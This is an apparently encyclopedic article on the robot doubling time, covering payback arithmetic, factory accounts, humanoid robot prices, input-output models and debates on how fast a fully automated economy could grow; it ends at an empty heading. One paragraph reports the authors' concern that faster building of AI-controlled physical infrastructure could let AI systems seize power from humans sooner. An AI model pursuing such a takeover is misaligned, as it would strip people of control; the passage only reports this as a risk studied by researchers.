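# Robot doubling time and the speed of an industrial explosion

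## What the robot doubling time measures and why it matters

The robot doubling time is how long it takes for the stock of robots and other machines that do physical work to double. Researchers use it to describe a possible future economy in which AI systems and robots do every task in production, including building more robots and factories. Today, a firm that adds machines soon needs more people to run them, so the supply of workers limits how fast production can grow. Full automation would remove that limit. Production could then grow as fast as machines can build more machines, and the accelerating growth that might follow is called an industrial explosion.

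*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) centres on the robot doubling time. Forethought, a research organisation, published the piece, which Davidson and Hadshar call a rough research note, shared for feedback. In the comments on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, Davidson adds that the scenario assumes plentiful AI labour at the level of the best humans, but no smarter.

### Three stages

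Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to speed up first through better use of people. In this stage, which they call AI-directed human labour, manual workers might wear cameras and microphones while AI systems watch, advise them second by second, redesign the factory's processes and coordinate large projects. They estimate that this would raise physical output to about 10 times today's level, rounding down from 12, the product of three rough factors: 2 for bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, 3 for running every firm like the top firms, and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs once AI does their old work. One LessWrong commenter relayed an objection from David Manheim that the best workers may outperform the average by far more than a normal distribution implies, which would make the estimate too low. It could also be too high, because top firms are productive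 partly due to their workers, and the calculation may count them twice. Either way, the gain comes only once, because the number of humans stays roughly fixed and they can only work so efficiently.

The self-reinforcing loop starts with fully autonomous robot factories. Robots take over physical tasks gradually, and people keep the jobs where they hold the strongest advantage until no such jobs remain. From then on, machines can make more machines without human help. The authors expect many early robots to specialise in making more machines, because no other use of them would be worth as much.

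The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build structures at the atomic scale. The argument is that small things are quicker to build because they have more surface for their volume, so they can take in more material per unit of mass. Bacteria, for example, reproduce faster than large animals. Davidson later agreed that small-scale biotechnology belongs in the same category, and that an economy might skip the robot stage.

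An industrial explosion would start later and run more slowly than an intelligence explosion, the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. A newly trained AI model can also run as millions of copies at once, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions.

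### What doubles

The word "robots" is misleading because Davidson and Hadshar count all "physical actuators", including factory arms, self-driving excavators, cranes and machine tools as well as humanoids, and because they describe a whole network of factories replicating, rather than a single robot building a copy of itself. Some of these factories make parts for the machines that make parts for other machines. Freitas and Merkle (2004) had made the same point about a single site in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*: a factory that can make all its own parts replicates even if none of the machines inside it could replicate itself.

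This makes a simple count of robots a poor guide in the early years. The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Annual production is growing faster, doubling about every three years on average across all types, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Both figures describe human workers making a fairly small product in ordinary factories, rather than self-replication, and the number of robots could double several times without much effect on the economy. The doubling time becomes informative once machines do most of the work. By then the number of robots has to grow in step with the rest of physical capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure), because robots can't produce anything without factories and electricity.

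### Payback time and doubling time

The arithmetic therefore works with physical capital as a whole. Call its value K. In a year it yields output worth vK, after subtracting the materials and energy used up on the way. A share s of that output, the reinvestment share, goes into new capital, and people consume the rest. Meanwhile a fraction d of the existing capital wears out. Capital grows by svK − dK a year, so its growth rate is

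g = sv − d

and its doubling time is 0.69/g, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The growth rate here compounds continuously. An economy that doubles every year has a g of 0.69, not 1.

Payback time, the time a machine or factory needs to produce output equal to its own cost, is 1/v. Doubling time can be shorter, because new machines help build more machines before the payback period ends. Davidson and Hadshar's simplest example treats the two as equal, so a $1 billion factory that produces $1 billion of value a year implies a doubling in one year. If all output goes into new capital that starts work at once and never wears out, the growth rate g is 1 and capital doubles in 0.69 years, a little over eight months. Delays lengthen the doubling time. If every new machine took a full year to go from committed materials to first output, the same one-year payback would give a growth rate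 of about 0.57 and a doubling time of 1.2 years.

Reinvestment and wear matter at least as much, as some illustrative values show:

| Output per unit of capital a year (v) | Reinvestment share (s) | Wear a year (d) | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.69 years |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.77 years |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.4 | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | 6.9 years |
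| 0.5 | 100% | 10% | 0.4 | 1.7 years |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 0 | never |

Davidson acknowledged on LessWrong that the note implicitly assumes 100% reinvestment. Today's share is about 20%, and Davidson said doublings would take five times as long if that continued. This figure is right only if nothing wears out. With 10% wear, the table shows a ninefold slowdown, and with less productive capital, growth stops. The bottom row is close to how economies behave now. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

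Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, also finds that a fully automated economy would double roughly once a year, even if a robot could pay for itself much faster. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker earns back its price in about six weeks. With that payback time, the formula implies that robots would double every month. But six weeks covers only the price of the robot, and a growing robot population also needs new mines, steel mills, power stations and buildings, which take far longer to pay for themselves. The fourth part of Binder's technical series, *The AI industrial explosion*, defines payback time more broadly, as the time a sector's capital needs to replace itself, including every indirect input. Under this definition, each sector's payback time sets an upper limit on the growth of the whole economy.

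### Earlier studies of self-replicating factories

The mathematician John von Neumann began the serious study of machine reproduction in the 1940s. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine follows instructions on a tape to pick out the right pieces, assembles a duplicate, and then copies the tape into it. He later recast the problem on a grid of simple cells, each with 29 possible states, where he could treat it rigorously. He asked whether a machine could reproduce at all and did not estimate how long it would take. His first model also assumed a supply of ready-made parts, which left out most of what an industrial economy does.

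A 1980 NASA summer study tried to fill that gap. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. The team picked a replication time of one year as a trial value rather than deriving it, then estimated, subsystem by subsystem, how heavy a seed would have to be to produce 100 tons a year. The estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tons, so a one-year replication time was consistent with a 100-ton seed, though the team called the numbers crude.

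The growth table for the lunar factory shows how a one-year replication time can produce two different growth rates. If each factory works only on its own replica, one factory becomes 1,024 after 11 working years, including a first year spent unpacking. If all the factories work together on the next unit, and each new one joins in as soon as it is finished, the total after the same 11 years is 33,617. The number of factories then grows by a factor of about 2.7 per working year instead of 2, so it doubles every 0.69 working years. The table counts two calendar years for every working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night, so the one-year replication time is two years on the calendar.

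The NASA team spent much of its effort on closure, its term for whether a factory system can make everything it needs. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had estimated that such a system could make 90 to 96% of its needs, with the rest shipped in as "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics and ball bearings. The team thought industry on Earth had already achieved closure, at least when people are included, because an industrialised nation is in effect a self-replicating "organism" of humans and machines. Whether the machines can do it alone remains open. Practical attempts have been modest. In January 1981 the Japanese firm Fanuc opened a plant where robots made other robots, with about 100 supervisory staff planned for the first year. Freitas and Merkle report that it failed economically and eventually shut, and that a new version opened in 1998. Even at Fanuc, the robots assembled other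 robots from parts supplied to them.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson added machines that can replace human workers to a standard economic growth model. World product in the model doubled every 16 years without these machines and every 18 months with them. Raising the share of output that goes to each kind of input by a fifth cut the doubling time to under six months, while reserving a small set of jobs for humans lengthened it to 27 months. Hanson assumed that new capital appears instantly and never wears out, both of which shorten the doubling time, and part of the growth comes from computer prices that halve every two years. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek reviewed later models and found it a robust conclusion that growth becomes far faster once machines can reproduce themselves without human labour, even if people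 still do all the research. Automating research as well would accelerate growth further.

### Why the speed matters

Small differences in the doubling time become very large differences in output. A thousandfold expansion takes ten doublings, which is 10 years if output doubles every year, 20 years if it doubles every two years, and 60 years if it doubles every six years, as today's robot stock does. The doubling time also affects how soon smaller goals can be reached. Binder estimates that giving the whole world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than 10 times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings.

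Faster doubling has a starker effect on rivalry between states, because it makes a head start matter more. If economies double every 16 years, a country with a two-year head start has about 9% more production than its rival. At a two-year doubling time it has twice as much, and at one year four times. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that in a fast industrial explosion the leading country in AI and robotics could soon gain a decisive economic and military advantage. A country with a fifth of world output would need only two doublings to match everyone else combined, if the others stood still. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leader could outgrow the whole world in this way, and whether authoritarian states might be better placed to do it. How much a country reinvests also becomes a strategic choice. In the first part of the technical series,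 *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares two countries of equal size, one of which reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years the first has about twice the production of the second.

Davidson and Hadshar also worry about AI systems seizing power from humans. Many routes to such a takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, so building it faster could make a takeover possible earlier. New factories would also supply energy and computing power, which would feed back into the intelligence explosion, and would speed up technologies whose progress is limited by physical experiments. Some LessWrong commenters doubted that any of this would be decisive. They argued that a sufficiently strong superintelligence could arise from better software on existing chips and would not need to wait for an industrial build-out. Davidson replied that the note does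 not assume such a system. The doubling time therefore matters most if AI can do human work but cannot find a way around the need for factories.

Davidson and Hadshar try to estimate the initial speed, rate of acceleration and maximum speed of growth for that world. Using factory accounts and robot prices, they estimate an initial doubling time of about one year with current physical technology, although they end their appendix with the looser figure of "a few years". Robots should get cheaper to make as production grows, and they expect the stock to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, a thousandfold expansion that began at one doubling a year would take about five and a half years instead of ten. They suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, based on comparisons with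 fast-breeding animals such as fruit flies. They first presented this as an upper bound on speed, but Davidson withdrew that description after a commenter objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. He added that the estimate could also be too fast, since fruit flies may be incapable of rebuilding an economy.

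## Estimates from factory accounts and robot prices

The one-year figure for the initial doubling time comes from two calculations in an appendix to Davidson and Hadshar's note. Both assume today's physical technology, plus cheap and plentiful AI labour that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies. One calculation starts from the accounts of American factories, and the other starts from the price of a humanoid robot.

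### American factories

Value added is what a factory's output is worth after subtracting the materials, energy and services it buys in. US manufacturing produced $2.67 trillion of value added in 2022, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series, using $5.46 trillion of fixed assets, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the bureau's capital accounts. Davidson and Hadshar report $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, which are a thousand times too small, but the error doesn't affect the ratio, which is all the calculation needs. Their figures imply that manufacturing capital takes about 2.1 years to produce value added equal to its own value. The figures for 2023 give 2.0 years.

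The note takes this payback time as the doubling time. If all output goes into new capital and nothing wears out, capital grows at a compound rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. If 10% of capital wears out each year, doubling takes 1.8 years, so the note's "about two years" is a fair starting point.

Davidson and Hadshar then make four adjustments, two of which lengthen the doubling time. First, complex factories often take more than a year to build, and hurrying costs extra, though they consider this a small factor because some ambitious projects have finished within a year. Second, the ratio ignores the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. Robots would do that work instead, and they must be counted as capital too. The other two adjustments shorten the doubling time. Automated factories can run day and night, and very capable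 AI management could get two to four times as much output from them. Davidson and Hadshar think that running day and night outweighs the labour cost, and they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

The claim about build times holds better in some countries than in others. According to Epoch AI, Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint. Similar projects take two years or more in most Western countries, although refitting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months. If all new capital came into use a year after the economy committed the materials, the 1.4-year doubling time above would become 2.0 years.

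The gain from running factories round the clock probably covers the cost of robots, though by less than one might expect. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the US economy and, at this step, treats labour as free. In its model, staffing every plant continuously raises the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.85 a year, or by about 40%. The gain isn't threefold because many plants already run more than one shift and machines still need maintenance. It would offset robot costs of up to a little over a quarter of value added, so robots would have to cost about half as much as the workers they replace. That seems likely if the robots last for several years.

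Most of the result therefore depends on the gain from AI management. Davidson and Hadshar start from a factor of 6, which multiplies 2 for better workers by 3 for better-run firms, both taken from their estimate for AI-directed human labour. The first factor rests on studies in which workers three standard deviations above average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the mean. The second rests on studies in which firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They then cut 6 to between 2 and 4, because a sixfold reduction "seems aggressive" when new factories are hard to build quickly. No measurement supports the size of that cut. The factor for better workers is also questionable, since a fully automated factory has no workers to bring up to the level of the best. To shorten the doubling time, AI would have to get more output from the same machines, and a good welder's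 lead over an average one is weak evidence of how much more it could get.

The table applies the growth formula to several versions of the estimate, again with all output going into new capital.

| Assumption | Output per unit of capital a year | Payback time | Doubling time, no wear | Doubling time, 10% wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots absorb half of value added, no other gain | 0.24 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 4.9 years |
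| Today's ratio | 0.48 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| AI management doubles output | 0.96 | 1.0 year | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
| AI management quadruples output | 1.93 | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |

Without the management gain, the factory accounts suggest a doubling time of about two years, or nearly five if robots cost as much as workers and nothing offsets that cost.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure for this question because the $5.4 trillion is not all machines and buildings. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Private and government fixed assets* series includes intellectual property products, such as software and research. Poleg, in *What American Business Capital Is Made Of*, puts the intellectual property share at 15.1% for American business as a whole. If manufacturing had the same share, its physical capital would come to $4.6 trillion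 and double in 1.2 years, ignoring wear. The true share is probably higher, because chemical companies, a group that includes drug makers, hold 27% of manufacturing's fixed assets.

Other features of the ratio make it too optimistic. It covers bakeries and clothing factories as well as machine-tool plants, and machinery makers hold only 6% of the total. The estimate therefore assumes that a dollar of value added in a bakery could instead have been a dollar of new machinery. It also leaves out the mines, power stations and building firms that supply the factories, though these can be included by using national input-output tables.

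### The price of a humanoid robot

In the second calculation, Davidson and Hadshar assume that humanoid robots able to do any physical task a person can become available tomorrow. The robots cost what today's robots cost, and AI systems direct them as well as the best human workers direct themselves. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and Davidson and Hadshar double that for skill, which gives $240,000 of work a year. They take $100,000 as the price, from a range of $30,000 to $150,000, so the robot pays for itself in five months. Across the full price range, the payback time runs from six weeks to seven and a half months.

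The authors call this too simple, mainly because a robot's price covers only a small fraction of the cost of the factory that made it. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of output. If the number of robots has to double every year, the number of factories does too, and their cost has to be spread over one year of output instead of ten. This makes the factory cost per robot ten times higher. With a two-year doubling time, it is five times higher.

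The note doesn't write this out as an equation, but it amounts to one. Let c be the share of a robot's price that pays for factories and equipment, and T the doubling time in years. In thousands of dollars, a robot covers the cost of its successor when

240T = 100(1 − c) + 100c × (10/T)

The left side is what the robot earns in one doubling time. On the right are the ordinary costs of building a robot, followed by the factory costs at their inflated level. If factories account for 20% of the price, T is 1.1 years. At 50% it is 1.6 years, and if the whole price were factory cost it would be 2.0 years. This matches the range of one to two years that Davidson and Hadshar reach by rougher reasoning. (They say that a robot earns six times as much in two years as in five months. The right figure is 4.8, but the difference hardly matters.)

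Their second reason for a longer doubling time is that building quickly costs more than building slowly. A new factory takes one to two years to build today, and the note says a five-month doubling would require building one in weeks, a 50-fold speed-up. That looks exaggerated, because a 50-fold speed-up would mean one to two weeks per factory, and a five-month doubling leaves more time than that. Even a fivefold speed-up would be expensive, though, and the problem mostly goes away at a two-year doubling time.

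Finally, the authors halve the result. Part of a robot's price today pays for engineers, managers and other knowledge workers, whose work AI would do almost for free. The authors argue that if this work is half the cost, the doubling time also halves, to a year or less. But halving every cost in the equation above shortens T by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5, because faster doubling pushes the factory cost per robot back up. The range becomes 0.7 to 1.4 years. This still supports a doubling time of about a year, but a shorter one depends on factories making up a small part of the price.

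A harder problem is that the $240,000 figure values the robot's work at today's wages, which are high because workers are scarce. Once robots outnumber human workers, another robot's work is worth much less unless there are more machines and materials for it to work with. The payback calculation is therefore more accurate for the first robots than for the billionth. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the factory accounts.

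### Inconsistencies in the note

The table summarising both methods at the start of the appendix inverts both ratios. It gives the doubling time as value added divided by capital, which would be 0.48, and as a worker's wage divided by the robot's price, which would be 2.4. These are growth rates per year, not lengths of time. The worked calculations use the correct ratios, so the error affects only the table.

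The disagreement over the final answer is more serious. Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at about a year in the main text, but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Just before that, they give three reasons to expect the faster end of their range. People will still be helping to build robots, existing factories can switch to making them before anyone has to build new ones, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. But doubling every two years is slower than anything in that range. A reader could reasonably conclude that the estimate is anything from under one year to three. The appendix's calculations fit the main text better, but "a few years" may better reflect how sure Davidson and Hadshar are.

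### How fast robot numbers grow now

Observed growth is slower than the estimate. The world's stock of industrial robots took six years to double. Epoch AI puts the average doubling time for annual robot production at about three years, but doubling times differ greatly between types of robot.

| Robot type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
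| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which can't help build factories. Robotic arms, which are used in manufacturing, have the slowest growth in the table. Humanoids have the fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work.

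Humanoid production would also soon run into a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The humanoid design that Epoch AI priced needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought the entire supply. That is 30 times 2025 production, and humanoid makers would reach it in about two and a half years at the current growth rate. Reducer supply could grow, since making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms that chipmaking does. Epoch AI considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

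Production can also grow much faster when demand surges. In the Second World War, growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, fast enough to double output about every eight months. Tank output grew 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI applies the accelerations from its most comparable cases to robots and gets doubling times of 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots, all with human workers and managers running production. If demand surged at the end of 2027, it finds that humanoid production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. Starting from the 200,000 a year it projects for 2027, production would double every six to eight months.

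Neither the slow figures nor the fast ones are a good test of the one-year estimate. Sales of robotic arms grow slowly because car and electronics makers need a limited number, and because each arm still needs people around it. Full automation would remove the need for those people, and the robots' usefulness in building more robots would raise demand. Wartime aircraft production could double in months because the government took over car plants, along with the steel, power and workers that supplied them. The wartime figures therefore overstate how fast the whole stock of physical capital could grow, since it has nothing outside itself to draw on.

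### The argument from slow deployment

Some sceptics expect robots to spread slowly even after the technology works. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, discuss when AI systems could sustain and expand their own population without any human labour. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

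Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. Lee saw them at a university six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The hardware worked and needed no breakthrough. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that a mixture of repair costs, the human labour needed for maintenance, and thin profits has held them back. Similarly, the software for Waymo's driverless taxis now works, but replacing most taxis will still take years of building factories and winning regulators' approval. For humanoids, Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype that matches human abilities and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

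Cotra replies that poor AI holds humanoid robots back more than poor hardware does. On this view, an AI that could control existing robots well would have tens of thousands of them to use, with production rising. Lee accepts that manufacturing growth becomes quite predictable once it starts, but puts more weight on durability, since a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is useless at almost any price.

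Durability also affects the payback calculation. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year has to last five months to cover its own price, not counting the cost of a factory. If it lasts a week, it does about $4,600 of work. Davidson and Hadshar's calculation leaves out breakdowns and repairs. Full automation wouldn't make motors last longer, although robots could do the repairs. Starship's other problems, maintenance staff and low margins on lunch deliveries, matter less for the doubling time because they arise in an economy where people still do much of the work.

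Lee's timetable is also faster than it sounds. Going from the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 to a stock of 100 million takes between 12 and 13 doublings. Over 10 to 20 years, that is one doubling every 10 to 19 months, close to what Davidson and Hadshar expect. The larger disagreement is over when robots will be good enough for these doublings to begin.

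## Estimates from national input-output tables

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other, so it includes the suppliers that factory accounts leave out and lists bakeries separately from machine makers. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the method to a fully automated economy and is the most detailed test so far of Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a one-year doubling time.

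### How the calculation works

A simple example is an economy with two industries, steel mills and machine shops, that use the same kind of machine. A machine in a mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a shop makes one new machine a year from 10 tonnes of steel. Each shop machine therefore needs one mill machine to supply its steel, so two machines together make one new machine a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out annually, the stock grows at a rate of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per year and doubles in 1.7 years.

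That is this economy's Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth it can sustain with given production methods if all output goes into new capital. The economy grows this fast only if half its machines are in each industry. If too many are in the mills, steel piles up unused, while too many in the shops leaves machines idle for lack of steel.

Binder does the same calculation for 398 US industries, using tables for 2017, the latest year available at this level of detail. For each dollar of an industry's output, the data show how much of every other product it uses up, how much capital it needs, and how fast that capital wears out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year, and buildings and other structures lose 2 to 4%. Binder also adds the public roads, water systems and power plants that industries rely on, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to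 $34 trillion.

If x is the list of every industry's yearly output, steady growth at rate g requires

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital that lets every industry grow at the rate g. Household consumption and foreign trade are set to zero. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices, guarantees that there is a highest possible growth rate and that one mix of industries can sustain it.

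### Results for the United States

The estimate depends heavily on how many hours plants run, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives four versions. "Full capacity" means no machines are idle during existing shifts. "Emergency" means plants run day and night, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. The last version, a theoretical ceiling, assumes no stops. Each row of the table includes the costs in the rows above it.

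| Growth rate a year | Current use | Full capacity | Emergency | No stops | Doubling time, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| With robot and computing costs | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| With costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 year |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
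| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

Binder expects an automated economy to run between the emergency level and the ceiling, which implies a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years before accounting for consumption.

At the assumed prices, the cost of robots and computers has little effect on growth. A $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers, and a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces the mental work of about 130. The second figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's processing power, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing each cost ten times as much, growth at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and the doubling time rises to 1.5 years. That fall of two-fifths is hard to call insignificant, though Binder wrote in an August 2026 article that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth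 significantly.

The result doesn't seem to be specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation, at current plant use, for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable. These tables have only 45 industries, and averaging over such broad groups seems to lower the result a little, giving a US rate of 0.54 instead of 0.61. China is not included because good data are lacking.

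### Construction lags

A construction lag costs more the faster an economy grows, because capital tied up in an unfinished building could otherwise have been making more capital. Suppose capital produces a times its own value each year, and the output becomes useful after L years. Growth today then comes from the capital that existed L years ago, which was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL). So

g = a·exp(−gL)

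With a lag of half a year, doubling a from 0.8 to 1.6 raises g only from 0.59 to 0.98. With a two-year lag, the same doubling raises g from 0.38 to 0.54. Further gains in machine productivity therefore add less and less to g unless construction also speeds up.

The lags in the table average six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because builders commit materials gradually, a six-month average lag corresponds to a project that takes about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also tries average lags of two years for structures and six months for equipment. Growth then falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year before any allowance for costlier mining, and the economy still doubles in a year and a half.

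### Mines and oil

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note objected that mines take far too long to open. Exploration and feasibility work usually take more than a decade, then planning and permits take 1.8 years and construction takes 2.6. Davidson replied that robots can double faster than every three years even if a mine takes three years to build. If robots double every year, they can open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle, though they must spend a larger share of their work on mining.

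That reply turns the delay into an expense, because a dollar committed to a mine three years early could otherwise have grown to almost six at a growth rate of 0.59 a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder tests how much such an expense might matter by rerunning the model with mining capital costs raised 2 to 20 times. Making copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines five times as expensive lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.78 a year. Doing the same for mines of iron, gold and other ores lowers it to 0.75.

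The decade needed for exploration is harder to shorten by spending more, but known deposits would supply the early expansion. About 800 million tonnes of copper have been mined and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take roughly that much again, which is less than the 980 million tonnes in reserves. A fivefold expansion would take about 3,200 million tonnes, more than the 2,100 million in all identified deposits. Ore grades would also fall from about 0.5% copper today to 0.25%, doubling the capital needed per tonne of copper. Aluminium is abundant and could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the equipment would be somewhat bulkier.

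Oil is a bigger problem. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building a second capital stock the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned in the process. Building five times today's stock would take more oil than is left. Natural gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

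An economy could switch to electricity instead, but it would grow more slowly. With costs projected for 2030, the Von Neumann growth rate at emergency use is 0.45 a year if solar panels with four-hour batteries supply the grid and 0.50 if nuclear plants do, compared with 0.79 for fossil fuels. The solar figure is optimistic, since Binder agreed with a commenter that four hours of storage is not enough. Neither the solar nor the nuclear figure includes construction lags. Lags like those in the table would lower the solar rate to about 0.40, for a doubling time of 1.7 years.

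The headline doubling time of 1.2 years is therefore too short for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. The table allows for more expensive fuel by simply doubling mining capital costs, which lowers growth only to 0.70. Binder's later article, however, says an electrified economy would double in closer to two years than one.

### Consumption and demand

As Davidson conceded, the one-year estimate assumes full reinvestment, far above today's share of about a fifth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for consumption with a standard rule from economics, the Ramsey rule:

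growth with consumption = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the growth rate under full reinvestment, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. The table's bottom row fits η = 1.5 and ρ = 0.1. At emergency use, these values imply reinvesting a little over half of what is left after replacing worn-out capital.

Americans now invest far less than that. Binder argues that the share is low because labour is scarce, and extra factories are of little use without people to staff them. Once robots can do the work, investment earns far higher returns, and countries that consume heavily risk falling behind those that don't. On that argument half seems a reasonable guess, but in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such a world.

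Some LessWrong readers doubted that anyone would want so much output. One asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that automated factories on an empty planet could keep doubling whether or not the local animals wanted their products, and that arms races or grand ideological projects could absorb any amount of output. The first reader thought these were special cases rather than a normal extension of today's economy.

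In the model, factories buy most of the new machines, so consumer demand does not limit the growth rate, but whoever controls the factories must still want more of them. The desire to give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American could plausibly drive the first three or four doublings, since it would take that much output. Further growth would need another motive, such as rivalry between states.

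### Chip production

Also on LessWrong, one commenter suspected that production of cutting-edge semiconductors would be the hardest thing to double every year. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that starting more plants could compensate for long lead times. The commenter still doubted that money could speed up such a complex industry, and suggested that the trouble might come after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Someone else pointed out that the most advanced lithography machines may be hard to multiply, while older kinds of chip would be much easier.

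The input-output model can't answer this question. It assumes that every industry can expand in proportion to the capital it receives, so it misses any process that more spending can't speed up. Some of its data also group semiconductors into larger categories, which Binder acknowledged could hide a shortage.

### The transition from today's economy

The growth rates so far apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. To reach that mix, machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of US output to 17.1%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%.

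In the steel-and-machines economy, starting with the wrong mix of machines can delay the first doubling. Suppose 90 of the 100 machines are in mills, 10 are in shops, and none can move between them. At first the shops make 10 machines a year, just enough to replace the ones that wear out. If every new machine goes to the shops, the two industries reach balance after 2.2 years. The total stock doubles after 3.0 years, and then every 1.7 years.

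The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out the same kind of transition for 71 US industries, while keeping everyone's consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Utilities, which are mainly electricity, take the longest to double because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

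| Years until utilities reach | 2 times today | 4 times today | 8 times today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current plant use, no lags | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency use, no lags | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Emergency use, half-year lag, 50% of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 | not given |
| Emergency use, one-year lag, 30% of output invested | 6.7 | more than 10 | not given |

The first doubling takes about four years under mid-range assumptions, and the second takes about two. Investing more than 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down unneeded buildings for parts saves a few months at most, because the surplus is mainly housing, which people live in and factories have little use for. If people went on consuming 80% of output, utilities would still double in just under six years, ignoring lags.

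Binder's model may overstate early growth, because it assumes that full automation arrives all at once and investors respond immediately. It may also understate early growth, since industry will probably have shifted towards robots and machinery before automation is complete. Either way, a one-year doubling time fits the first few years poorly. It fits the later doublings better, once the machinery and metals industries have caught up.

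### Production methods designed for robots

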